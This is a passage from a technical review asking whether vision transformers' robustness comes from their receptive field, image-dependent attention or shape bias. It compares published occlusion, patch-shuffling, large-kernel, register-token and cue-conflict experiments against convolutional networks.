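The theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that can influence a unit. One 3×3 layer covers 3 pixels across, and each further layer adds one pixel on either side, so L layers at stride 1 (without skipping positions) cover 2L + 1 pixels across. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three such layers, which cover 7×7 pixels. The field grows much faster when layers shrink the grid, and a deep ResNet's theoretical field eventually spans the whole image, but a ViT's does so in an earlier layer.

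But most pixels in a theoretical field have little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible effect on the unit. They measured the effect by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to each pixel. Central pixels matter most because more paths lead from them to the unit. In one dimension, three layers of width 3 provide seven paths from the central pixel but only one from each outermost pixel. Over many layers, the influence approaches a bell curve. For n layers with kernels of width k and equal weights, its standard deviation in pixels is

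$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty 3×3 layers have a theoretical field 41 pixels across and an effective field with a σ of 3.7 pixels. Increasing the depth to eighty layers roughly quadruples the theoretical field, to 161 pixels, but only doubles σ, to 7.3 pixels. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the effective field grew with the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the 0.5 in the formula. They also found that residual connections make the effective field smaller and that training tends to enlarge it.

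By the same formula, one large kernel reaches further than a stack of small ones with the same theoretical receptive field. Fifteen 3×3 layers and a single 31×31 layer both span 31 pixels, but σ is 3.2 pixels for the stack and 8.9 for the large kernel.

### How far trained transformers attend

A ViT's theoretical field is the whole image after one block. To find out how much of that range trained models use, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, computed the mean attention distance of each head, an analysis that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had introduced. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their positions in pixels, then for one image with N patches it is

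$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert$$

If a 16-pixel patch has attention weights of 0.67 on itself, 0.24 on its neighbour and 0.09 on the next patch along, its average attention distance is 0.24 × 16 + 0.09 × 32, or 6.7 pixels. Raghu and colleagues averaged this distance over 5,000 images.

Raghu and colleagues confirmed that ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M have both local and long-range heads in the lowest layers, and found only long-range heads in the highest. In large ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, the early layers attended only over long distances. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone was less accurate than a comparable ResNet on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, while the JFT version was more accurate on all three. This shows that early access to the whole image is not enough for robustness, but it doesn't show that long-range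 attention is harmful, because the two versions differ in training data.

Attention distance also overstates how much distant patches matter, because the residual connection carries each patch's own vector past the attention layer. Raghu and colleagues therefore measured effective receptive fields too. ViTs had larger fields than ResNets in the lower layers, and the ViT fields became much more global about halfway through the network, but they still depended strongly on the central patch. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) likewise found that a trained ViT-B relied mainly on the central patch and only slightly on the others. A larger ViT had a wider effective receptive field, but only after training.

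### Removing and shuffling patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested the idea by removing parts of ImageNet's validation images. They divided each 224×224 image into 196 patches and set every pixel in some of them to zero. In the main version, they chose the patches at random and averaged the accuracy over five runs. They compared ViT, DeiT and T2T (a transformer that forms its tokens in several steps) with convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, a strong one.

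With half the patches missing, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Even with 90% missing, the larger DeiT-B reached 37%. Naseer and colleagues also removed foreground or background patches selectively, using the attention of DINO, a ViT trained without labels, to estimate how much foreground each patch contained. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on whole images to 71.3% when foreground patches were removed and 68.1% when background patches were removed. Removing background patches probably did more damage because they cover more of the image.

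They attributed these results to a "dynamic receptive field", meaning that attention shifts towards whatever informative patches remain. Attention maps fit this explanation, since DeiT-B's early layers attended everywhere and its later layers concentrated on the visible patches. But the explanation combines the ability to reach distant patches with the ability to choose among them for each image.

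A further test suggests that choosing which positions to weight matters more than reach. Naseer and colleagues shrank each image to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 frame. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 5.4%. The object is complete and its parts are closer together than before, so the network needs less reach. But black pixels fill two-thirds of the frame, and the ResNet includes their positions in its final average, while a transformer's class token can give them little weight.

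Naseer and colleagues cut images into tiles and shuffled them at random. The DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks, and removing the position embeddings made a ViT less sensitive to shuffling. Without these embeddings, attention treats the patches as an unordered set, so shuffling whole patches cannot change the class token's output. The experiment shows that DeiT depends little on how patches are arranged, which is a different property from combining evidence from distant parts of the image.

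### Could the patch grid or the augmentation explain it?

The random masks affect convolutional networks and ViTs differently. With half the patches black, only about one in 16 visible interior patches has four visible neighbours, so a convolutional network has to process artificial edges almost everywhere. A ViT with 16-pixel patches never mixes visible and blacked-out pixels in its first layer, because the masks follow its patch grid.

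Naseer and colleagues changed the grid to test whether the ViTs' lead depended on the masks aligning with their patches. The ViTs did especially well when each masked square covered exactly 2×2 patches. Their lead over the convolutional networks narrowed considerably when the squares were much larger, on a 4×4 grid, and hid much of the image. But they remained ahead on an 8×8 grid that does not align with their patches, with masks moved off the patch boundaries, and with single pixels blacked out at random. Alignment therefore enlarges a lead that exists without it. The offset masks hurt ViT-L noticeably more than the other transformers, which Naseer and colleagues suggested might be due to its size and its lack of DeiT's heavy augmentation.

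DeiT's training augmentation is a more serious confounder. Its usual recipe includes CutMix and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of a training image, so the model has seen many pictures with regions missing or pasted in from other images. Naseer and colleagues list their ResNet-50 as trained without augmentation. In Bai and colleagues' tests, CutMix alone closed the gap between a ResNet and DeiT-S in robustness to textured-patch attacks.

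Naseer and colleagues partly controlled for augmentation in one experiment. They trained DeiT models on Stylized-ImageNet without any augmentation. These models were still more robust to missing patches than a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, but no more robust to shuffled tiles. CutMix and random erasing therefore can't explain the whole occlusion result, though the advantage on shuffled images seems to depend on training.

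In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison, between ConvNeXt and Swin models of similar size, compute and clean accuracy. They replaced patches with ones from another image instead of blacking them out. Swin lost much less accuracy than ConvNeXt as the number of patches they replaced grew.

They then retrained both families with Patch Mixing, which inserts foreign patches into training images and mixes the labels in proportion. ConvNeXt matched the original Swin on foreign patches and nearly matched it on shuffled tiles, where its accuracy rose by over 20 points at the finest shuffles. Swin gained little on foreign patches. Patch Mixing closely resembles the foreign-patch test, so the results on three other sets of occluded objects are more informative. SMD pastes objects such as drones and skateboards onto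 ImageNet photographs, NVD consists of simulated scenes, and ROD contains photographs of real objects behind blocks or cardboard. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with top-five accuracy for NVD and ROD.

| Model | Clean | SMD | NVD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 40.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T with Patch Mixing | 82.1 | 48.9 | 26.1 | 42.6 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 41.9 |
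| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1 | 49.4 | 21.9 | 48.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S with Patch Mixing | 83.2 | 50.1 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 60.4 | 20.5 | 44.3 |

On SMD, Patch Mixing reduced Swin's lead over ConvNeXt only from 8.9 to 7.6 points for the tiny models and from 11.0 to 10.3 for the small ones. This is good evidence that Swin has some advantage with pasted objects that Patch Mixing does not provide. But ConvNeXt was ahead on NVD even without Patch Mixing, and the small ConvNeXt was also ahead on ROD. Lee and colleagues called the difference between the families "incontrovertible", which is true for foreign patches and pasted objects but not for occlusion in general.

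### Separating reach from image-dependent weights

Ordinary self-attention has a long reach and computes its weights from the image. Other token mixers have only one of these properties, or neither:

| Reach of one layer | Same weights for every image | Weights computed from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Short | small convolution | attention within windows |
| Long | very large convolution, MLP-Mixer, frozen attention | ordinary self-attention |

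If robustness comes from a large receptive field, a convolution with a very large kernel should be about as robust as attention. If it comes from selecting among patches, attention restricted to small windows should be robust despite its small receptive field.

#### Attention within windows

Naseer and colleagues found that Swin, too, withstood missing patches much better than ResNet-50. The SMD results are more informative because ConvNeXt's kernels and Swin's standard windows both span 7×7 positions. Swin's large lead over ConvNeXt in those results is therefore hard to attribute to reach, but is consistent with an advantage from image-dependent weights. In Pinto and colleagues' comparison, however, Swin had no such advantage over ConvNeXt on the usual shifted test sets.

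Bhojanapalli and colleagues blocked attention between distant patches on clean images. In most cases, accuracy fell less than when they blocked the same number of patch pairs at random, so attention between nearby patches mattered more than attention between distant ones. But the class token could still exchange information with every patch, so information could still pass indirectly between distant patches.

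A stricter experiment would train the same ViT with several attention window sizes, prevent the class token from passing information between windows, and compare the models on distribution-shifted images at equal clean accuracy. None of the studies discussed here did this.

#### Very large kernels

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31×31. The models below were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Scores are accuracies in per cent, and the ImageNet-C scores cover only the highest severity.

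| Model | Token mixer | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-152x4 | 3×3 convolution | 85.4 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 39.9 |
| ViT-L | self-attention | 85.2 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 49.9 |
| RepLKNet-31B | 31×31 convolution | 85.2 | 29.4 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7×7 convolution | 85.8 | 33.9 | 45.5 | 53.2 |

RepLKNet and ViT-L had the same clean accuracy, and RepLKNet did better on two of the three shifted sets despite being a much smaller model. Image-dependent weights are therefore unnecessary for this level of robustness. But ConvNeXt-B scored higher than RepLKNet on all three sets with much smaller 7×7 kernels. ConvNeXt-B was 0.6 points more accurate on clean images, which may explain part of its lead, but the result gives no evidence that kernels larger than 7×7 are decisive for robustness.

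Chen and colleagues also retrained RepLKNet with 3×3 kernels, using the same augmentation and schedule. Accuracy fell from 29.4% to 14.6% on ImageNet-A, from 43.9% to 32.9% on ImageNet-R and from 49.2% to 39.1% on ImageNet-C. They don't report clean accuracy for the small-kernel version, so it may simply be a worse classifier overall.

That objection doesn't apply to their occlusion test. When they removed patches containing half of the foreground information, RepLKNet lost 25.1 points of accuracy with large kernels and 61.8 with small ones, while ViT-B lost 44.4. Lower clean accuracy would leave the small-kernel network with less accuracy to lose, so it cannot explain the larger loss. This is the best evidence that a large receptive field protects against missing patches. It also counts against Naseer and colleagues' account, because RepLKNet's kernels cannot shift towards the visible patches.

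For other shifts, the benefit of larger kernels is harder to separate from clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt with five kernel sizes on ImageNet alone.

| Kernel | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4 | 5.2 | 28.9 |
| 7×7 | 80.7 | 7.8 | 29.9 |
| 13×13 | 81.3 | 9.9 | 31.0 |
| 31×31 | 81.4 | 10.2 | 31.3 |
| 51×51 | 81.6 | 10.7 | 31.8 |

Between the smallest and largest kernels, clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points, ImageNet-A accuracy by 5.5 and ImageNet-R accuracy by 2.9. Taori and colleagues found that one extra point of clean accuracy usually brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A in this range, so a 5.5-point gain is, if anything, small. The ImageNet-R gain is also unremarkable, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments ResNet-DW outperformed ResNet-50 by 1.3 points on clean images and 2.1 on ImageNet-R, although both used 3×3 kernels.

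*The Counterattack of CNNs in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) provides somewhat better evidence that a larger receptive field improves robustness. It tested convolutional networks that had learned their features without labels, with a linear classifier on top. Enlarging the kernels from 9×9 to 15×15 notably improved robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C but slightly lowered clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Yet the version with 3×3 kernels was already more robust than Swin-T, so other parts of the design or training must also have mattered.

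#### Frozen attention

Freezing the attention weights would isolate the effect of computing them from each image. For example, a researcher could average a trained ViT's attention maps over many images, use these averages for every image and retrain the remaining layers. The model would keep its patchify stem, block layout and global receptive field. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test on shifted images.

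The MLP-Mixer is the nearest substitute, but Morrison and colleagues' comparison of it with DeiT cannot isolate the effect of its fixed weights because the models were also trained differently.

### Register tokens and accuracy under shift

Newer work on register tokens gives some evidence of how a ViT uses information from the whole image. Large ViTs tend to turn a few patches in uninformative regions, such as plain background, into tokens with unusually long vectors. These outliers can attract a large share of the attention, a behaviour called an attention sink. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) added empty tokens, called registers, to the input during training, and the outliers disappeared from the image patches. The registers then stored information about the whole image instead of the outliers.

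Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, measured how this affects accuracy under distribution shift. They used DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. The usual classifier received the class token and the average of the patch tokens. Their alternative replaced the patch average with the average of the registers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

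| Change | Model size | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone trained with registers, usual classifier | Base | −0.3 | −1.0 | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| | Large | +0.4 | +2.4 | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| | Giant | +0.6 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Register average replaces patch average | Base | −0.4 | +3.3 | +3.7 | +1.5 |
| | Large | −0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| | Giant | −0.5 | +2.7 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

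Training with registers improved most scores, but it also raised clean accuracy for the two larger models. Giving the registers to the classifier is more interesting because it raised accuracy on every shifted set while slightly lowering clean accuracy. All these models can attend to the whole image, so the gain comes from which summary of the image the classifier receives rather than from a larger receptive field.

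Two other studies of registers provide less evidence about natural shifts. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examined the outliers in several architectures, but evaluated its linear classifiers on ImageNet's ordinary validation images. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found a small set of neurons that create the outliers and activated those neurons at chosen positions in an already trained model. Placing outliers over misleading text in an image improved robustness to such typographic attacks by 43%. The outliers there mask local information, so the improvement comes from suppressing a harmful region rather than from using information from distant ones.

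## Testing whether shape bias explains it

According to the shape-bias explanation, attention makes a model rely more on shape, and this makes it more accurate on shifted images. For example, a model that recognises a cat by its outline should still recognise it in a picture that has lost the fur's pattern. Researchers can test the two claims separately. If attention raises shape bias, transformers should rely on shape more than convolutional networks trained the same way. If shape bias improves robustness, training that increases it should make both kinds of network more accurate on shifted images.

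### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard measure of shape bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane, and 48 texture images, three per category. A texture image might show elephant skin or, for objects without a characteristic surface, such as bottles, many of the objects side by side. They used style transfer to give each object the surface of a texture image, so that a cat's outline might be filled with elephant skin. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

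Cue-conflict images are statistically closer to photographs than silhouettes and edge drawings are, though the latter seem a simpler test because they contain almost no texture. Convolutional networks did much worse than people on both silhouettes and edge drawings, but they might have failed because pictures so unlike photographs are unfamiliar to them.

If a model gives the shape category for $n_s$ images and the texture category for $n_t$, then

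$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Suppose a model classifies 200 images, choosing the shape category for 60, the texture category for 40 and some other category for 100. Its shape bias is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, although only 30% of its answers follow shape. A model with 6 shape decisions, 4 texture decisions and 190 others would also score 60%, although it recognises the shape or texture in only 10 of the 200 images.

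People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. AlexNet has almost twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 but makes more errors on both clean and corrupted images, which counts against a simple link between shape bias and robustness.

### Shape bias across architectures

Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT-S had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, which is about the same size. However, they compared a transformer trained with heavy augmentation with a ResNet trained without it, so the difference may come from the training recipe.

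Pinto and colleagues tested a wider range of models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They reported plain accuracy on the cue-conflict images, which is the 30% in the example above rather than the 60%. They also used ImageNet-9 to measure reliance on backgrounds. The last column shows how many points of accuracy a model loses when a background from a random class replaces one from the correct class.

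| Model | Accuracy on cue-conflict images | Loss from a random background |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-50x1 | 31.1% | 7.0 |
| BiT-152x4 | 37.2% | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 30.6% | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 35.2% | 3.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.8% | 4.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 47.2% | 4.0 |
| Swin-B | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Swin-L | 30.1% | 4.5 |

On cue-conflict images, the transformers' shape-recognition scores span 20 points, while ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B differ by less than 0.2. However, ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of only 77.9%, against 85.5% for ConvNeXt-B. A weaker classifier should recognise fewer shapes, so the ViT may prefer shape more strongly despite the similar scores. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are better matched, with almost the same size and clean accuracy, yet ConvNeXt-L, the convolutional network, scored 5 points higher. The attention within windows that Swin-L uses evidently does not raise this score.

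ViT-L/16 remains the best evidence that attention increases the use of shape. It is 17 points ahead of Swin-L despite slightly lower clean accuracy. This lead could come from its attention, which covers the whole image, but it could also come from its 16-pixel patches, where Swin uses 4-pixel ones, or from its larger size. In this test, the large versions of ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin beat their base versions by 16.4, 4.5 and 3.1 points, respectively.

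Attention showed no advantage in the background results either. ConvNeXt depended least on the background, and the transformers lost about as much accuracy as the best BiT network, which lost 4.5 points. The BiT networks may be capable of better scores, since Pinto and colleagues used the standard image preprocessing that lowered BiT's accuracy elsewhere in their study.

### A test of shortcuts

Pinto and colleagues also examined whether attention stops a model from relying on the simplest feature that works. They joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training images, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a model could solve the task using either half. They fine-tuned each model on these pairs for three epochs and then randomised one half of each test image.

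With random photographs, every model except ViT-L/16 kept at least 99.6% accuracy. With random digits, those models fell to between 48% and 49%, about chance. They had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles. ViT-L/16 did nearly the same, with 95.7% and 52.8%. In ViT-B/16, attention was spread out in the first layer and concentrated on the digit in later ones, so the model did not use the whole image even though it could.

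This experiment shows that transformers take shortcuts, but not that they prefer texture, because a digit is recognisable mainly by its shape. It is still sometimes grouped with tests of texture bias. The digit alone was also enough to classify every training image, so training did not require the models to learn the vehicles.

### Criticism of the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict images push networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also fills the background, so the texture category occupies more of the picture than the shape category. People answered by clicking icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to outlines. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues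 had told participants to choose the texture, and the participants still showed a substantial shape bias. But that control used the same kind of response screen, so it does not rule out an effect of the icons.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles; a 6×6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while mostly preserving edges. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The figures below are percentages of the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

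| Model | Parameters (millions) | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 25.6 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 25.6 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 28.6 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| ViT | 86.6 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| DeiT | 86.6 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| Swin | 87.8 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 |
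| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The ResNet-50 trained with the basic recipe kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

The two alterations differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between cues. By their image measurements, the filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape signal. A network that used both cues equally would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. They acknowledged that the filter leaves some texture visible. Comparing models under the same alteration is safer, though training with masked or pasted patches may have prepared some models for shuffled tiles.

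Such a comparison gives little support to the idea that attention is what matters. A better training recipe raised the ResNet-50's score under local shuffling from 27.6% to 61.8%, nearly level with a ViT more than three times its size. DeiT and Swin scored about ten points higher. But a model that does well on shuffled tiles depends less on how parts are arranged, so this lead does not show that transformers use shape more and, if anything, suggests that they need it less.

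*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. The study asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Limiting the possible answers also inflates the networks' scores. On average, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified 20% of the shapes when they had to choose among the test's categories, and 4% when they could choose any ImageNet class.

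In their strongest example, they reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. Clean accuracy fell but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose, even though the networks had not become better at recognising shape. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise simply because a damaged network loses its ability to recognise texture faster than its ability to recognise shape.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry. Each test image preserves only the relevant cue. Kim and colleagues rank all of the model's possible answers and average the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank:

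$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the correct label's rank for image i, and N is the number of images. If a model ranks the correct label first, second and hundredth on three images, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. They calculate sensitivity separately for shape and texture, so a model that recognises both cues well no longer looks the same as one that recognises neither.

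They also computed a relative preference from the two sensitivities. The standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the network is not strongly biased towards texture. But Kim and colleagues criticised the suppression experiments for neglecting low-level texture and for still using relative scores.

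REFINED-BIAS is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether any one model prefers shape. Its images never put shape and texture cues in conflict, and the two kinds of cue come from different classes. The value of 0.49 therefore depends partly on which classes are easier to recognise, for example whether hourglasses are easier than strawberries.

The ranking of transformers depends on the test. On REFINED-BIAS, Swin and CMT, a model that combines convolution with global attention, were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. On the cue-conflict images, Swin had a lower shape preference than the ViT, and CMT had about the same preference as the ViT. Kim and colleagues attributed the higher sensitivity to better processing of local features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers recognise shapes because of global attention.

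### How training changes shape bias

Training can change shape bias far more than architecture does. Geirhos and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the class. Naseer and colleagues did the same with transformers and reached 87% for the tiny DeiT and 93% for DeiT-S, which is close to the human figure.

They also gave DeiT-S an extra token and trained that token to imitate a shape-biased ResNet-50. Predictions from this shape token had a shape bias of 47%, compared with 39% for the ordinary class token. Both tokens pass through the same attention layers, so the difference comes from what each token learned to extract.

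In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scaling and shifting parameters of its normalisation layers on stylised images. The network then classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. The convolutional filters stayed fixed, so the network must already have had usable shape features but given them little weight.

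Ordinary augmentation also affects shape bias. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. On REFINED-BIAS, mixing or masking images, distorting textures, and contrastive learning (which trains a network to give altered versions of an image similar representations) all increased shape preference. DeiT's recipe includes Mixup and CutMix, so augmentation could account for at least part of its lead over ResNet-50 in shape bias. According to Burgert and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) also traced texture bias mainly to training objectives and augmentation.

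The two tests give different results for adversarial training. On the cue-conflict images, it increased shape preference more than the methods designed to do so, but on REFINED-BIAS it had no significant effect. Researchers who use only one of these tests may therefore conclude that a training method increases shape bias when the other test would show no change.

Language supervision also seems to bring models closer to people. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and its ViT kept 75.8% of its accuracy under local shuffling, close to the human figure of 76.3%. The plain ViT and DeiT in the same comparison have the same number of parameters and kept 63.6% and 73.0%. DeiT came within three points of CLIP without captions, so language is not necessary for most of the improvement over the plain ViT. CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of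 the captions.

Results for other large models are consistent with this. On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all their OpenCLIP models, which learn from captions, and in all their DINOv2 models, which do not. The cue-conflict test detected this preference in every DINOv2 model but in only one of the three OpenCLIP models.

### Whether a higher shape bias improves robustness

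Shape bias could plausibly improve robustness. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that rain, snow and noise easily disturb fine texture, while an object's shape remains fairly stable. Their ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was more accurate than the ordinary one under most of the distortions they tested, including noise and reduced contrast, but not under blur.

The results on ImageNet-C, in the paper's appendix, are less favourable. They are given as mean corruption error on the usual scale, where lower is better.

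| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training on stylised images alone gave the network a shape bias of 81% but did not lower its corruption error. It reduced errors on all three kinds of noise and increased them on zoom blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Clean accuracy fell by 16 points while corruption error hardly changed, but this does not show that the network became more robust. Its latest training used only stylised images, so ordinary photographs are themselves a shift for it and clean accuracy is no longer a fair baseline. Training on both kinds of image lowered corruption error and kept clean accuracy near its original level.

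Naseer and colleagues found much larger losses in transformers. Training on stylised images raised the mean corruption error of DeiT-S from 54.6 to 84.0 and that of the tiny DeiT from 71.1 to 94.4. These models were also more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Naseer and colleagues concluded that a stronger focus on shape makes both transformers and convolutional networks more vulnerable to corruptions.

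The experiment does not establish that shape bias caused the harm. The shape-trained DeiTs were trained without augmentation, because heavy augmentation made training on stylised images unstable, whereas the ordinary DeiTs were heavily augmented. DeiT-S's clean accuracy also fell from about 80% to 52.5%. This is below the 56.5% of AlexNet, whose corruption error is 100 by definition, so the shape-trained DeiT-S performs fairly well on corrupted images for such a weak classifier. The results do show that a shape bias near the human level is not enough to make a transformer accurate on corrupted images.

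Mummadi and colleagues designed a better test by raising shape bias in several ways while keeping clean accuracy at about 87%. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, using photographs, stylised photographs or edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings made from photographs by an edge-detection network. They then trained every network except the photograph-only one further, with ordinary photographs in the training data. The table gives each network's decisions on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from them, and average accuracy over the ImageNet-C corruptions.

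| Training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

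Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues described the edge-trained network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs, which is true when measured by the number of shape decisions but not by the usual ratio. Their main conclusion holds with either measure, since neither tracks robustness.

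They argued that stylised images help because they act as strong augmentation. Varied surfaces teach the network to tolerate changes in appearance, and the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings, which supports this explanation. Follow-up experiments extended the findings to 200 classes and larger convolutional networks, but none of the networks was a transformer.

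Broader comparisons have not established a link between shape bias and robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, for the finding that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. Kim and colleagues found that sensitivity to both shape and texture rose with accuracy among their ResNet-50s. This suggests that good classifiers use both cues, but it does not bear directly on robustness because they measured accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet images.

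Most of this evidence concerns corruptions, where shape bias may matter least because fog and blur damage outlines as well as surfaces. Shape bias is more likely to help when texture is missing or misleading. Geirhos and colleagues found that small patches of texture are not enough for this kind of shift. They tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose units can use only small regions of the image. With regions 9 pixels across, a BagNet included the correct class among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of stylised ones, even after training on stylised images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79% on the stylised images after the same training.

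Even so, a higher score on cue-conflict images does not guarantee better recognition of drawings. ViT-L/16 recognised 47.2% of the shapes in Pinto and colleagues' test and Swin-L only 30.1%, yet Swin-L was about three points more accurate on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Swin-L's clean accuracy was about one and a half points higher, which may explain its lead on the drawings, but ViT-L/16's better shape recognition had no visible benefit on either dataset.

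## Testing whether smoothing, grouping or low sensitivity explains it

The three remaining explanations are smoothing, grouping and low sensitivity to small input changes. They depend on what attention computes rather than on its range. Each predicts benefits under different shifts, and other token mixers could have the same properties.

| Explanation | Most benefit expected for | Little benefit expected for | Other mixers that could share the property |
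|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | noise that varies from patch to patch | fog, blur, new styles | pooling, fixed blurring filters |
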